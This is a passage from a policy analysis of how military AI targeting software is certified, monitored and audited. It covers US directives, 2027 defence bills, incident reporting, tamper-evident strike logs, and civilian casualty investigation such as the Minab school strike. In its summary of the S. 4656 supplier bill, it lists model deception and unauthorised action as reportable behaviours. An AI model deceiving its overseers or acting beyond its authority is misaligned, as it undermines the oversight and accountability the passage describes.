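The criteria specify no error rate. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set, but it contains none. Two groups of officials could therefore follow the directive, review the same results for the munition and reach opposite decisions.

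Risk to bystanders also has its own entry only before development, which is odd because nobody can measure it yet. It should come up again under the later criteria on testing, law and human judgement, but a separate entry before fielding, with the predicted number of civilian deaths beside the measured error rates, would make it harder to miss.

The approval has no expiry date and lasts until a substantial change takes the weapon outside the scope the officials wrote down, so the wording of that scope is important. "Attacks tanks in a defined area" would cover use in a crowded city, which officials could exclude by writing "attacks tanks on open ground, away from roads in civilian use".

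### Aviation and NATO

Aviation has a much longer record of certifying dangerous machines, and its regulators work separately from the manufacturers. They want any failure that could cause a catastrophic crash of a large aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours under the zero-failure rule. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers built the software, and trace each requirement to the code that meets it.

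That method does not work for a neural network, because no particular line of its code makes it recognise a runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been developing a substitute in which developers define the operating conditions, show that their training data cover them, document the training and stop the model from learning before approval. The agency published its first guidance in 2021 and extended it in 2024 to systems that work as a team with a person. In November 2025 it proposed detailed rules, leaving the most autonomous systems for later. The American aviation regulator's 2024 roadmap also begins with models that no longer learn once in use.

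NATO does not seem to have published a finished AI certification standard that an outsider could apply to a weapon. Its members agreed in 2021 on six principles for responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch a system off. In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to turn those principles into checks, and aimed to finish it that year. The alliance's revised strategy of July 2024 called for a shared network for testing AI.

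The gap is partly institutional, because an aviation regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground, whereas NATO members decide for themselves what to field. A NATO certificate could still save work when several armies buy the same drone, if they accept each other's evidence. But even a complete aviation standard would leave out much of what matters in targeting, such as enemy deception and whether somebody has surrendered, because landing systems don't have to deal with either.

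### When the software changes every two weeks

The rule that retraining voids the launcher certificate is simple, but it could make the software more dangerous by delaying fixes. Suppose version 4.2 leads to ten wrong approvals a month and engineers have a fix that would halve them. If full recertification takes three months, officers will approve 30 wrong targets in that time, 15 of which the fix would have prevented. The army could suspend the software instead, but commanders may refuse if they have come to rely on it. The rule also gives developers a reason to save their changes for one large release, which makes a new fault harder to trace.

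The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested after each change, with automated tools where feasible, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers look for new operating states, such as a mode in which the munition circles without a radio link, and test each one. Testing only the changed parts is quicker, but if a change alters how the weapon moves from one state to another, testers may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system.

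Retesting only the changed part works well for a program made of separate parts. A neural network often has no single part that changed, because retraining can adjust millions of numbers at once. Suppose engineers add pictures of launchers in fog, and the new version does better in fog but mistakes 6 per cent of ambulances for launchers instead of 3 per cent. A tester who looks only at fog will miss the extra ambulance errors. Even on a standard set of 100 ambulances, the new version has about a 14 per cent chance of making three or fewer errors and so looking no worse than before.

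A third option is to approve a bounded range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes future modifications and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new application each time. For the launcher software, a plan might allow retraining on new pictures from the same sensors, for the same targets and area. Every update would have to stay within fixed error limits for ambulances, buses and drilling rigs.

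Directive 3000.09 could already accommodate something similar, since a modified weapon needs new senior approval only if it falls outside the approved scope. But a busy official might approve a scope so wide that nothing falls outside it. Developers can also get an unsafe version approved by submitting enough of them. If each unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, a developer who submits 20 has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit attempts and require new test images, and testers should report the failures.

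The three methods suit different changes. A setting that only stops the software from flagging long trucks could be added after a brief check, since it creates no new targets, though it may make the software miss a real launcher. Retraining within set limits could follow the approved plan. A new sensor, a new kind of target or a move from farmland to a city needs full recertification, because too much of the assurance case depends on what has changed.

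### The argument over speed

In NSPM-11, the White House orders agencies to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It does not specify which barriers are unnecessary, so its effect depends largely on the officials who carry it out.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to speed. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz are less alarmed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, but doubts whether everyone will trust this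 administration to apply the memorandum responsibly.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In November, Hegseth also issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

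The case for fielding military AI quickly is serious. The White House argues that competitors are already deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, and that AI can protect troops and make operations more precise. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy may be outdated within six months, and that the United States has to be able to respond to what its adversaries bring to battle. Soldiers can also die because of delay. If enemy drones kill four soldiers a month at a base and a new gun would stop half of those attacks, a six-month approval could lead to 12 deaths that the gun would have prevented.

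But that example supports fielding defensive guns quickly. Directive 3000.09 already exempts many supervised defensive weapons from senior review, so the Pentagon can field them faster without weakening the criteria for weapons that seek out targets. The calculation is different for a targeting tool. If a force carries out 300 strikes a month, 5 per cent hit the wrong target and each of those kills three civilians, 45 civilians die each month. A review that halved the error rate would save more than 20 lives a month for as long as the tool stayed in use. Whether that justifies the delay depends on what the force would do in the meantime, which both sides tend to leave out.

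Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, put the objection mostly in military terms in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He argued that weaker safeguards risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an allied government might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. Gallego did not cite a case, but asked whether the Pentagon had studied the danger. It seems plausible, since an enemy could benefit from making a drone attack a village without having to defeat the drone.

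Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, which the directive's senior review does not cover. He asked, too, whether the group that develops autonomous weapons has its own staff working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June but had heard nothing when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week. In the same article, he warned that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less concerned about the rewrite and trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he still wanted Congress to make human judgement a legal requirement.

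The argument also applies to software that the directive barely covers. The White House gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's standard framework for assessing AI models is not due until June 2027, and assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so a model used by a targeting cell of 40 people could influence hundreds of strikes without qualifying.

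### Whether the new directive has appeared

The 90-day period for updating Directive 3000.09 ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by 9 December. The 2023 text and its criteria therefore seem to remain in force, unless the Pentagon has issued a revision without publishing it. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change, so Congress could know of one before the public does.

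When the directive is updated, the criteria a system must meet before fielding will be the part to compare line by line. A revision could keep every mention of "human judgment" and still drop the monitoring requirement or require one official's signature instead of three. It could also improve the directive by adding an expiry date, or a maximum time for officials to reach a decision, which would address delay without weakening the evidence required. The White House wants the directive reviewed every year from now on. That is a sensible pace for a technology that changes this fast, but each review could also loosen the requirements.

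### What Congress might write into law

The main advantage of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 is that the Pentagon could not repeal a statute by itself, whereas it can change its own directive. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The Arms Control Association compares the bill with the House committee's sparer version.

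| | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Writes the existing process into law | Tells the Pentagon to update its policy |
| Testing | Sets criteria and makes the operational testing office responsible | Leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon |
| Design | Requires supervision, a way to stop the system, manual fail-safes, and records of how it selects targets | Asks the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues |

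Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft would also require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force. The draft would not define how much human judgement is appropriate, so it would write the directive's vaguest term into law without clarifying it. The requirement to record how a system selected its targets may be more useful, because an official can check whether the record exists. The draft would also give new work to the operational testing office, which already faces deep cuts.

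The House approach is easier to adapt when the technology changes, which is Rounds's concern, but it lets the department that wants the weapons decide how strict the rules should be. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged lawmakers in October to include strong safeguards in the bill.

The Senate did not debate its committee's version in July because a motion to take it up failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such a motion needs 60 votes. The House passed its bill eight days later. Negotiators worked from the two texts, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) described it as a proposal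 with differences still to settle, so it was not yet law. The Senate committee's rules on approval may not be in it unchanged, because negotiators can drop or rewrite either side's language.

The U.S. House of Representatives' negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), contains sections on standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones and on an alternative route for testing some programmes. Another section would stop trainee pilots from flying the T-7 jet until testing and corrective actions are complete. The launcher certificate needs this kind of restriction, which would still let the aircraft fly, but not yet with the people most likely to be hurt by anything left untested.

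## Monitoring in service and reporting incidents

Certification relies on tests that end before the system is used in war. While the launcher software is in use, farm traffic changes with the seasons, officers get tired and the enemy learns what the software misses. Monitoring means routinely checking for such changes. Through incident reporting, everyone else who uses the system learns what one unit has noticed. Both depend on records, so someone has to decide to keep them before anything goes wrong.

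### What to record

The table shows a record of one recommendation from the launcher software.

| Item | Example | Use to a later reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software 4.2, with its digital fingerprint | Confirm that it was the certified version, and run it again |
| Inputs | Drone video, second-sensor reading, map dated 3 March | Repeat the analysis, and spot outdated data |
| Output and confidence | "Launcher", score 91 | Compare scores with results over many strikes |
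| What the officer saw | Label already on the image, sensor reading behind a menu, 12 flags waiting | Separate a software error from a badly designed screen |
| Time taken | 14 seconds | Detect haste |
| Decision | Approved, with the officer's name and reason | Know whom to interview |
| Outcome | Vehicle destroyed, type unknown | Avoid counting an unexamined strike as a success |

Designers are probably most likely to leave out what the officer saw, because software can store its own output without storing the screen. A screenshot at the moment of decision would capture most of it. For a language model, the force has to keep the whole conversation, any hidden instructions, the documents the model retrieved and its settings. Even with these records, the model may answer differently when a reviewer repeats the question, so the stored answer may be the only evidence of what the officer read.

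The force should also record rejected recommendations and a random sample of objects that the software did not flag. Otherwise reviewers will see only the errors that led to strikes and won't know how many launchers the software missed.

Several American bills would make some of this compulsory. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, detailed enough for a review after an attack. A neural network has no readable chain of logic to store, so in practice engineers would have to keep the inputs and the exact model. The bill exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, and this exemption might cover the launcher software.

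Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is broader on this point. Under it, the Pentagon could not deploy AI that recommends targets for lethal operations unless the system had logging, record retention and continuous monitoring. Neither bill specifies how many years the records must be kept.

### Protecting and keeping the records

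A unit that has killed the wrong people has a reason to alter its log. Engineers can make changes detectable by adding to each entry a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate the hash in every later one to hide the change. If the unit also sends the latest hash every hour to an office outside its chain of command, even a completely rewritten log will not match the hashes that office holds. This does not prevent false entries or recover what nobody logged. Numbering the entries exposes deletions, and if the logger sends a regular signal, a break in that signal shows when someone has switched it off.

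A loitering munition destroys its own computer when it hits the target. The launch station can store the software version, the orders and the box on the map before take-off, but the munition has to transmit the rest of the record before impact, perhaps over a weak link. At 50 kilobits per second, a 20-kilobyte picture takes about three seconds to send, while a minute of ordinary video takes about 100 minutes. Engineers should therefore design the munition to send the label, score, position and one picture first. A second drone can film the attack, or the munition can carry a toughened recorder, although that adds weight and the enemy may find it first.

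If jamming blocks the transmission, nobody will know what the munition's sensors detected in its last seconds. Staff should enter "unknown", and a commander may have to limit missions that are likely to leave no record.

Strike records take up too little storage space to justify deleting them. An hour of video at five megabits per second takes 2.25 gigabytes, so saving an hour for each of 300 strikes a month would take 675 gigabytes a month, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. All the footage from 100 drones flying 20 hours a day would take about 1.6 million gigabytes a year, and a force might reasonably delete most of that after some months. It should keep strike records for at least as long as the system or any successor trained on its data remains in use. Families and outside groups may report a death years later, so when the force receives any allegation, it should also stop deleting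 footage from the place and time in question.

### Detecting a drop in performance

Each week, staff choose 200 of the software's recommendations at random and check them by hand. The normal error rate is 1 per cent, so they expect two errors, though they will find none in some weeks and four in others. They set the alarm at six errors because a threshold of three would cause a false alarm about one week in three, and staff would soon ignore the alarms.

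If *p* is the error rate, the chance of exactly *k* errors in 200 independent checks is

C(200, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 200. Adding the results for zero to five errors and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance that the alarm sounds.

| True error rate | Errors expected | Chance of an alarm in a given week | Average wait for an alarm |
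|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 2 | 1.6% | About 60 weeks |
| 2% | 4 | 21% | About 5 weeks |
| 3% | 6 | About 55% | Just under 2 weeks |
| 5% | 10 | 94% | About 1 week |

The alarm therefore sounds falsely about once every 60 weeks. If the error rate triples, the alarm still has about a one-in-five chance of staying silent for two weeks. A doubling takes even longer to detect. Staff can improve on this by also adding up errors over four weeks. An alarm set at 15 errors in 800 checks is about as likely as the weekly alarm to detect a doubling within the four weeks, with roughly a quarter as many false alarms.

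As with test scores, a total can hide a serious change in one group. Suppose 10 of the 200 recommendations concern long civilian trucks, and the error rate for those trucks jumps from 1 to 30 per cent while the rate for the others stays the same. The weekly alarm has about a 36 per cent chance of sounding. A separate alarm set at two errors among the ten trucks would have an 85 per cent chance, and would sound falsely about once in 230 weeks.

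Staff can also look for changes before anyone has confirmed an error. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write into law Directive 3000.09's requirement to monitor changes in a system's surroundings, data and use. For the launcher software, these might include darker images, a different mix of vehicles or officers clearing more flags an hour. If the software flagged 250 of every 10,000 objects last month and flags 400 this month, there may be more launchers or more mistakes. Staff can't tell which from the count alone, but it gives them a reason to investigate within days.

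### Most targets are never identified for certain

These calculations assume that checkers know the right answer, which they usually do not. Before a strike, a second analyst may see only the same long shape under a tarpaulin. Afterwards the vehicle is burnt wreckage, often in enemy-held territory. If checkers recognise only half of the errors, a rise in the true error rate from 1 to 3 per cent has about an 8 per cent chance of setting off the weekly alarm, instead of 55 per cent.

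A database that counts unchecked strikes as correct will understate the error rate. Suppose 15 of 300 strikes hit the wrong target, an error rate of 5 per cent, and troops later reach a random 30 of the sites. They can expect to find one or two of the errors. If the database counts the other 270 strikes as correct, it will show an error rate of about 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true figure. Engineers who then retrain the model on its "successful" strikes will teach it to repeat errors such as mistaking a drilling rig for a launcher. The database should record each strike as right, wrong or unknown, and commanders should see the number of unknowns beside any error rate.

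Several methods can partly address this problem. Staff can keep watching a sample of vehicles after an officer has rejected the flag. If a truck drives to a farm and starts drilling, they know it was not a launcher. The force also knows what its own lorries are, so it can count how often the software labels them launchers when they pass under its drones. Checkers can use a source that the software did not have, such as a report from someone on the ground. None of these methods directly measures errors among struck targets, and the vehicles that officers rejected were probably easier to recognise than those they approved. To measure errors among struck targets, somebody has to investigate particular strikes.

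### Incidents, near misses and unintended behaviour

An incident is an event in which the use of a system contributed to harm or to an unintended engagement. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but a person, a safeguard or luck prevented it. Unintended behaviour is anything a system does that its designers and commanders did not intend, whether or not anyone was in danger.

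If an officer approves a strike on a drilling rig that the software wrongly flagged as a target, and the strike kills the crew, that is an incident. If the pilot recognises the rig and turns away, it is a near miss. If the software starts labelling irrigation pipes as launchers during a training flight, it is unintended behaviour. Officers routinely reject false alerts and cannot report every one, so a sensible threshold for a near miss is a wrong target that got past the first human check.

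A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes near misses in its definition of an incident. It defines a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits, materially degrades a mission, or could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm. The word "causes" may be too narrow. If the software gives a correct warning, a rushed officer overlooks it and someone dies, the unit could decide that the officer caused the death and report nothing. The words "contributed to" would cover such cases, which testers need to know about because a better screen might prevent the next one.

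### Four proposals in Congress

The Senate committee's defence bill and the House reporting programme would collect reports of problems from across the Pentagon. S. 4656 and an October bill from Gillibrand and Republican Senator Jim Banks would mainly require companies to report problems. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the October bill.

| Proposal | What it covers | Main duty | Deadline |
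|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill | System failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Keep a central repository | None reported |
| House reporting programme | AI incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities | Report to one official, who analyses trends and coordinates fixes | "Prompt" |
| S. 4656 | Theft, tampering, security flaws and worrying behaviour in advanced models | Suppliers tell the Pentagon, which tells Congress | 72 hours or 7 days for suppliers, then 7 days for the Pentagon |
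| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Similar security events and behaviour, at suppliers with contracts worth $100 million or more | Suppliers report, and certify regularly that their information is accurate | 72 hours or 7 days, with certification at least every 90 days |

The main strength of the Senate repository, which the Arms Control Association describes, is that it includes near misses. A repository is only useful if people send it reports and somebody acts on them, and the House draft is more developed on both points. It would give the responsible official a way to get logs and model information quickly. If a problem needed a response across the department, the official would have to require a written plan and confirm that any fixes were in place before operations continued. The Pentagon would report yearly to the defence committees from 2027 to 2031, in unclassified form with an optional classified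 annex. The House committee approved its bill by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk.

The two supplier bills have firmer deadlines, but they are mostly about spying, stolen models and sabotage. In S. 4656, worrying behaviour includes deception, unauthorised action and anything else that poses a significant risk to national security or to the Pentagon's "operations, personnel, or systems". The list does not mention risks to civilians. A company that learns its model mistakes ambulances for launchers might have to report this as a risk to operations, or might conclude that it need not. The defence secretary could add such errors to the list and should do so.

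The $100 million threshold in the October bill is also better suited to covering large suppliers of language models than makers of targeting tools. A firm with a $20 million contract for the launcher software would fall below it, even if its product contributed to more deaths than a larger supplier's.

Schiff's bill is the clearest on civilian harm. It would put an incident repository in the Pentagon's operational testing office, outside the services that buy the weapons, and require a report to Congress every six months on critical incidents, including civilian deaths and injuries. The best arrangement would probably combine these reports with the House draft's access to logs and the supplier bills' deadlines. None of the four proposals had become law when the Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated defence bill.

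### Getting people to report

An airline crash in 1974 shows why a warning has to reach more than the people who first receive it. That December, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

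The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

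A military version could work in much the same way. An officer would describe a near miss to an office outside the chain of command, and that office would remove the names and warn every unit with the same software. The system would need secure networks and staff with security clearances. In a small unit, a date and place may be enough to identify the officer, so the warnings should leave those out too.

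Soldiers may not report incidents for several reasons. An officer who approved the wrong target may fear prosecution, and one who nearly did may see no reason to spend an hour on a form. A unit that relies on the software may worry that headquarters will take it away. Others may not know that the software was wrong. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill that draws on work by Senator Mark Kelly, would let operators report doubts about reliability or a confusing screen "without fear of reprisal". That should do more to encourage reports of near misses than reports from officers who fear prosecution.

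Possible crimes are the hardest case for confidential reporting. Schiff's bill would keep reports confidential except in cases of significant misconduct, including violations of law. The exception makes sense because a commander should not be able to escape a war-crimes inquiry by filling in a safety form. But an officer who has just helped to kill a family may not know whether the law was broken, and has a strong reason to wait for a lawyer before reporting. One compromise would protect honest reporting by barring the use of the report as evidence in any prosecution, while still letting investigators use the logs, the video and other witnesses.

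Suppliers may be reluctant to report faults because they fear losing a contract, being sued or revealing a trade secret. They can also blame the user, often with some justification, and may never see what happened on the battlefield. The House draft would forbid the Pentagon to punish a soldier or contractor "on the basis of that report alone". The Pentagon could still cancel a contract because the product is dangerous, as it should be able to, so suppliers would still have a reason not to report. Contracts can counter this by making it more expensive to hide a fault than to report one.

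A force can miss a pattern even when its units are fairly willing to report near misses. If ten units each have one near miss from the same flaw and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 89 per cent. The chance of three or more, which an analyst might need to see a pattern, is only about 32 per cent. The system should therefore create some reports automatically, for example whenever someone cancels an approved strike in its last minute. Analysts can also compare these with the voluntary reports to find units that probably have a reporting problem, such as one with 40 late cancellations and no reported near misses.

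### When to suspend use or reopen a review

A duty officer should be able to stop using a system at once, but restarting it should require approval from the official who certified it, or someone of equal rank, and sometimes full recertification. The force also needs a fallback that its crews have practised. Switching off a gun that protects a base from missiles could lead to deaths on the base, so a crew might move it to manual control instead.

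A rule to suspend use can still leave room for continued use. Schiff's bill would make the Pentagon "immediately cease all use" of a system that fails an initial compliance review, but the repair plan would have to include any justification for continuing to use it in the meantime. A fixed review date is also not enough, because software can change many times between reviews. Under the Coons–Reed bill, an approval would last three years and also cover "substantially similar" variants, and a developer that updates its software every two weeks would issue 78 versions in that time.

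All the triggers below except the last are for the launcher software. A force should set its own triggers before fielding a system, as it does with the written limit on wrong targets in the impact assessment.

| Event | Immediate response | Review to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Six errors in the weekly check of 200, or two among ten long trucks | Pause strikes based on the flags while staff examine the errors | Testing |
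| A strike on a medical vehicle, a school, people surrendering or friendly troops after the software flagged them | Suspend this version in every unit | Impact assessment, legal review and testing |
| The same kind of near miss in two units | Stop using flags for that kind of object | Red-teaming and testing |
| More civilian deaths than the impact assessment forecast, even if every strike seems lawful | Pause strikes based on the flags | Impact assessment and legal review |
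| A fingerprint that does not match the certificate, or a supplier's warning of corrupted training data | Suspend until engineers restore a version known to be sound | Testing and certification |
| Missing logs, or a logger that someone has switched off | Pause strikes based on the flags until recording resumes | Certification |
| Use at dusk, in a city, against a new type of target or at more than ten flags an hour | Stop that use | Impact assessment, legal review and certification |
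| Fewer than 187 launchers per 10,000 objects | Pause strikes based on the flags | Impact assessment and certification |
| A new enemy disguise, such as rockets in vegetable lorries | Require confirmation from another source | Red-teaming |
| An office language model that staff have begun using for target lists | Stop that use | Sorting, then every review the new use requires |

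## Finding out whether civilians were killed and whether AI contributed

A unit won't know to suspend its software after a strike if nobody has found out that the strike hit a school. Investigators need to establish what happened to the people there, and then whether the software contributed. Evidence from relatives, doctors and photographs can answer the first question even if the military stays silent, but the second depends mostly on records that only the military and its suppliers hold. A force can therefore admit to deaths long before it understands what its software did, and uncertainty about AI's role doesn't justify delaying that admission.

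On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The public soon had good evidence of who had died and who had fired the missiles, but people still dispute what AI contributed.

### From an allegation to a finding

An inquiry starts with an allegation, which may be a social media post, a call from a relative or a drone crew's doubts. Staff should log the place, time and reported casualties. The first casualty numbers are usually wrong. Airwars (2026), a non-profit group that records civilian deaths, collected reports from Minab that first listed 40 dead, then 149 dead students the next day and later a total of 168 dead. The first reports came within hours, and rescuers were still digging when they gave the early numbers, so changing numbers are a poor reason to dismiss an allegation.

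Staff then try to match the allegation to a strike, which can fail for mundane reasons. A witness may use a village name that is not on the military's map, or give Iranian time when the strike log uses universal time, which is three and a half hours behind. An ally may have dropped the bomb. In Minab the match was fairly easy. An official told the Associated Press that the American military knew it had carried out strikes nearby, though it took time to verify that one had hit a school (Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026).

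Imagery can show what a building was used for and what hit it. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area at the school as early as 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile, a weapon Iran does not have, striking the naval base beside the school that day. It also found that a precision strike had damaged the school at about the same time. But satellite images can't show how many people were under a collapsed roof.

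To find out whether civilians were killed, investigators need witnesses, hospital records and burial records. A teacher who survived told reporters that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, staff had moved children to the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that area. At first, rescuers could not identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, and many families had to wait for DNA tests.

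In April the county prosecutor lowered the death toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars does not accept a government's figure until independent sources support it, and at first it could confirm only 152 deaths. By October it had identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Its total was one more than the prosecutor's, a small difference given how badly the building was destroyed. Airwars researchers also reconstructed family trees, which helps to avoid counting a child twice under two spellings of the same name.

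The inquiry next has to decide how sure it must be. The Pentagon's 2023 policy set the standard at "more likely than not" (a chance above 50 per cent). UN missions often use "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. A threshold is sensible for one incident but can distort a total. If a force using the Pentagon's standard has 100 allegations, each with a 40 per cent chance of being true, it will confirm none, although about 40 are probably true. The force should also publish the doubtful cases, with a rough probability for each.

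A useful finding gives the number of dead, the unit that fired, the reasons for the mistake and whatever is still unknown. It also makes clear whether investigators found evidence that nobody was harmed or only failed to find evidence of harm. A force that looked only at aerial video can rarely show that nobody was harmed.

Redress may include a public admission, money, medical care and correction of any record that caused the strike. American condolence payments do not admit legal liability and can be small. More than 120 days after the strike in Minab, the US administration had still not directly accepted blame or released its findings, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

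### Why military counts are usually too low

The best-known check on an official count is *The Uncounted*, which the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published in The New York Times Magazine in 2017. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq after the Islamic State group lost the area. They interviewed witnesses, survivors and local officials, photographed bomb fragments, and gave the American-led coalition the coordinates of 103 strikes in three places to compare with its logs.

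Khan and Gopal found that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, so the rate they found was 31 times as high. Chance alone can't explain the gap, because in a random sample of about 100 strikes, a result of 20 per cent is compatible with a true rate as low as 13 per cent, still about 20 times the official one. But the three places were not a random sample of Iraq, so it would be a mistake to apply the 20 per cent to all 14,000 strikes.

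Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that killed civilians. This suggests that many of the dead were people the coalition had mistaken for its target, rather than bystanders. One survivor, Basim Razzo, lost his wife, daughter, brother and nephew when the coalition bombed two family homes in Mosul in 2015. The coalition posted its video of the strike online, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. It later offered Razzo $15,000, which he refused. The Netherlands, whose aircraft had carried out the strike, eventually paid him a much larger sum.

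Military counts of civilian deaths tend to be too low for several reasons. Analysts look for bodies in overhead video, which doesn't show people under roofs. They compare an allegation with a strike log that may be incomplete, and close the case if nothing matches. Investigators seldom visit the site or speak to survivors, often because the enemy controls the area. They may also assume that an adult man near a target was a fighter. The staff who planned a strike have little reason to search hard for evidence against their own work.

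Outside groups make mistakes in the other direction. They may count a fighter as a civilian, blame the wrong air force or repeat a government's propaganda. Airwars' rule about independent sources reduces that risk, but it will also leave out some real deaths that only one source reported.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Comparing two incomplete lists of deadly incidents can give an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the military confirms 40 incidents, an outside group records 100, and 20 are on both lists. The military has found 20 per cent of the group's incidents. If the lists are independent, its 40 incidents are probably also about 20 per cent of all incidents, so the total is probably about 200.

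If the lists contain *a* and *b* incidents and *m* incidents appear on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*, or 40 × 100 ÷ 20 = 200. The two lists together contain 40 + 100 − 20 = 120 different incidents, so about 80 are on neither. With so few matches, chance error alone gives a range of roughly 145 to 255 for the total.

Independence here means that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other, but in war it usually does. A strike on a market produces videos, funerals and a military inquiry, while a strike on a remote farm may produce none of these. The invented figures below give the same lists as before, but the true total is 300.

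| Place | All deadly incidents | On the military's list | On the outside group's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with a phone signal | 100 | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| Remote farms | 200 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

The simple estimate of 200 is too low because the matches come mostly from the towns, where both lists are fairly good. An analyst who knew which incidents happened on farms could make a separate estimate for each row and get 300. Often nobody knows what makes an incident easy to find, so the correction will be incomplete.

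The lists also depend on each other when the outside group tells the military where to look. Suppose the military learned of 15 of the 20 shared incidents only from the group. That leaves 25 incidents the military found by itself, five of which are also on the group's list. The same formula then gives 25 × 100 ÷ 5 = 500. An estimate based on five matches is very uncertain, but it suggests that 200 is too low.

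The estimate can also be too high. This happens when the military records mostly remote strikes and the outside group mostly urban ones, because few incidents then appear on both lists. It also happens when matches are missed. If a clerk misses five because the dates differ by a day, the estimate rises from 200 to 267. A third list, perhaps from hospitals, would help expose these problems. The estimate is of incidents, and multiplying it by the average death toll would probably overstate the deaths, since unrecorded incidents tend to be smaller.

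### The Pentagon's policy and its missing staff

An American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in August 2021. A year later Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, approved a plan to reduce such deaths and respond to them better. The plan put civilian harm specialists on planning staffs, where they could object to a target before a strike. It also set up a centre to study past cases, and Congress wrote the centre into law. The instruction that followed in December 2023 required commands to consider reports of harm from any source, including outside groups, and to keep the results in a shared system. Commands also had to consider acknowledging the harm and offering payments or other help.

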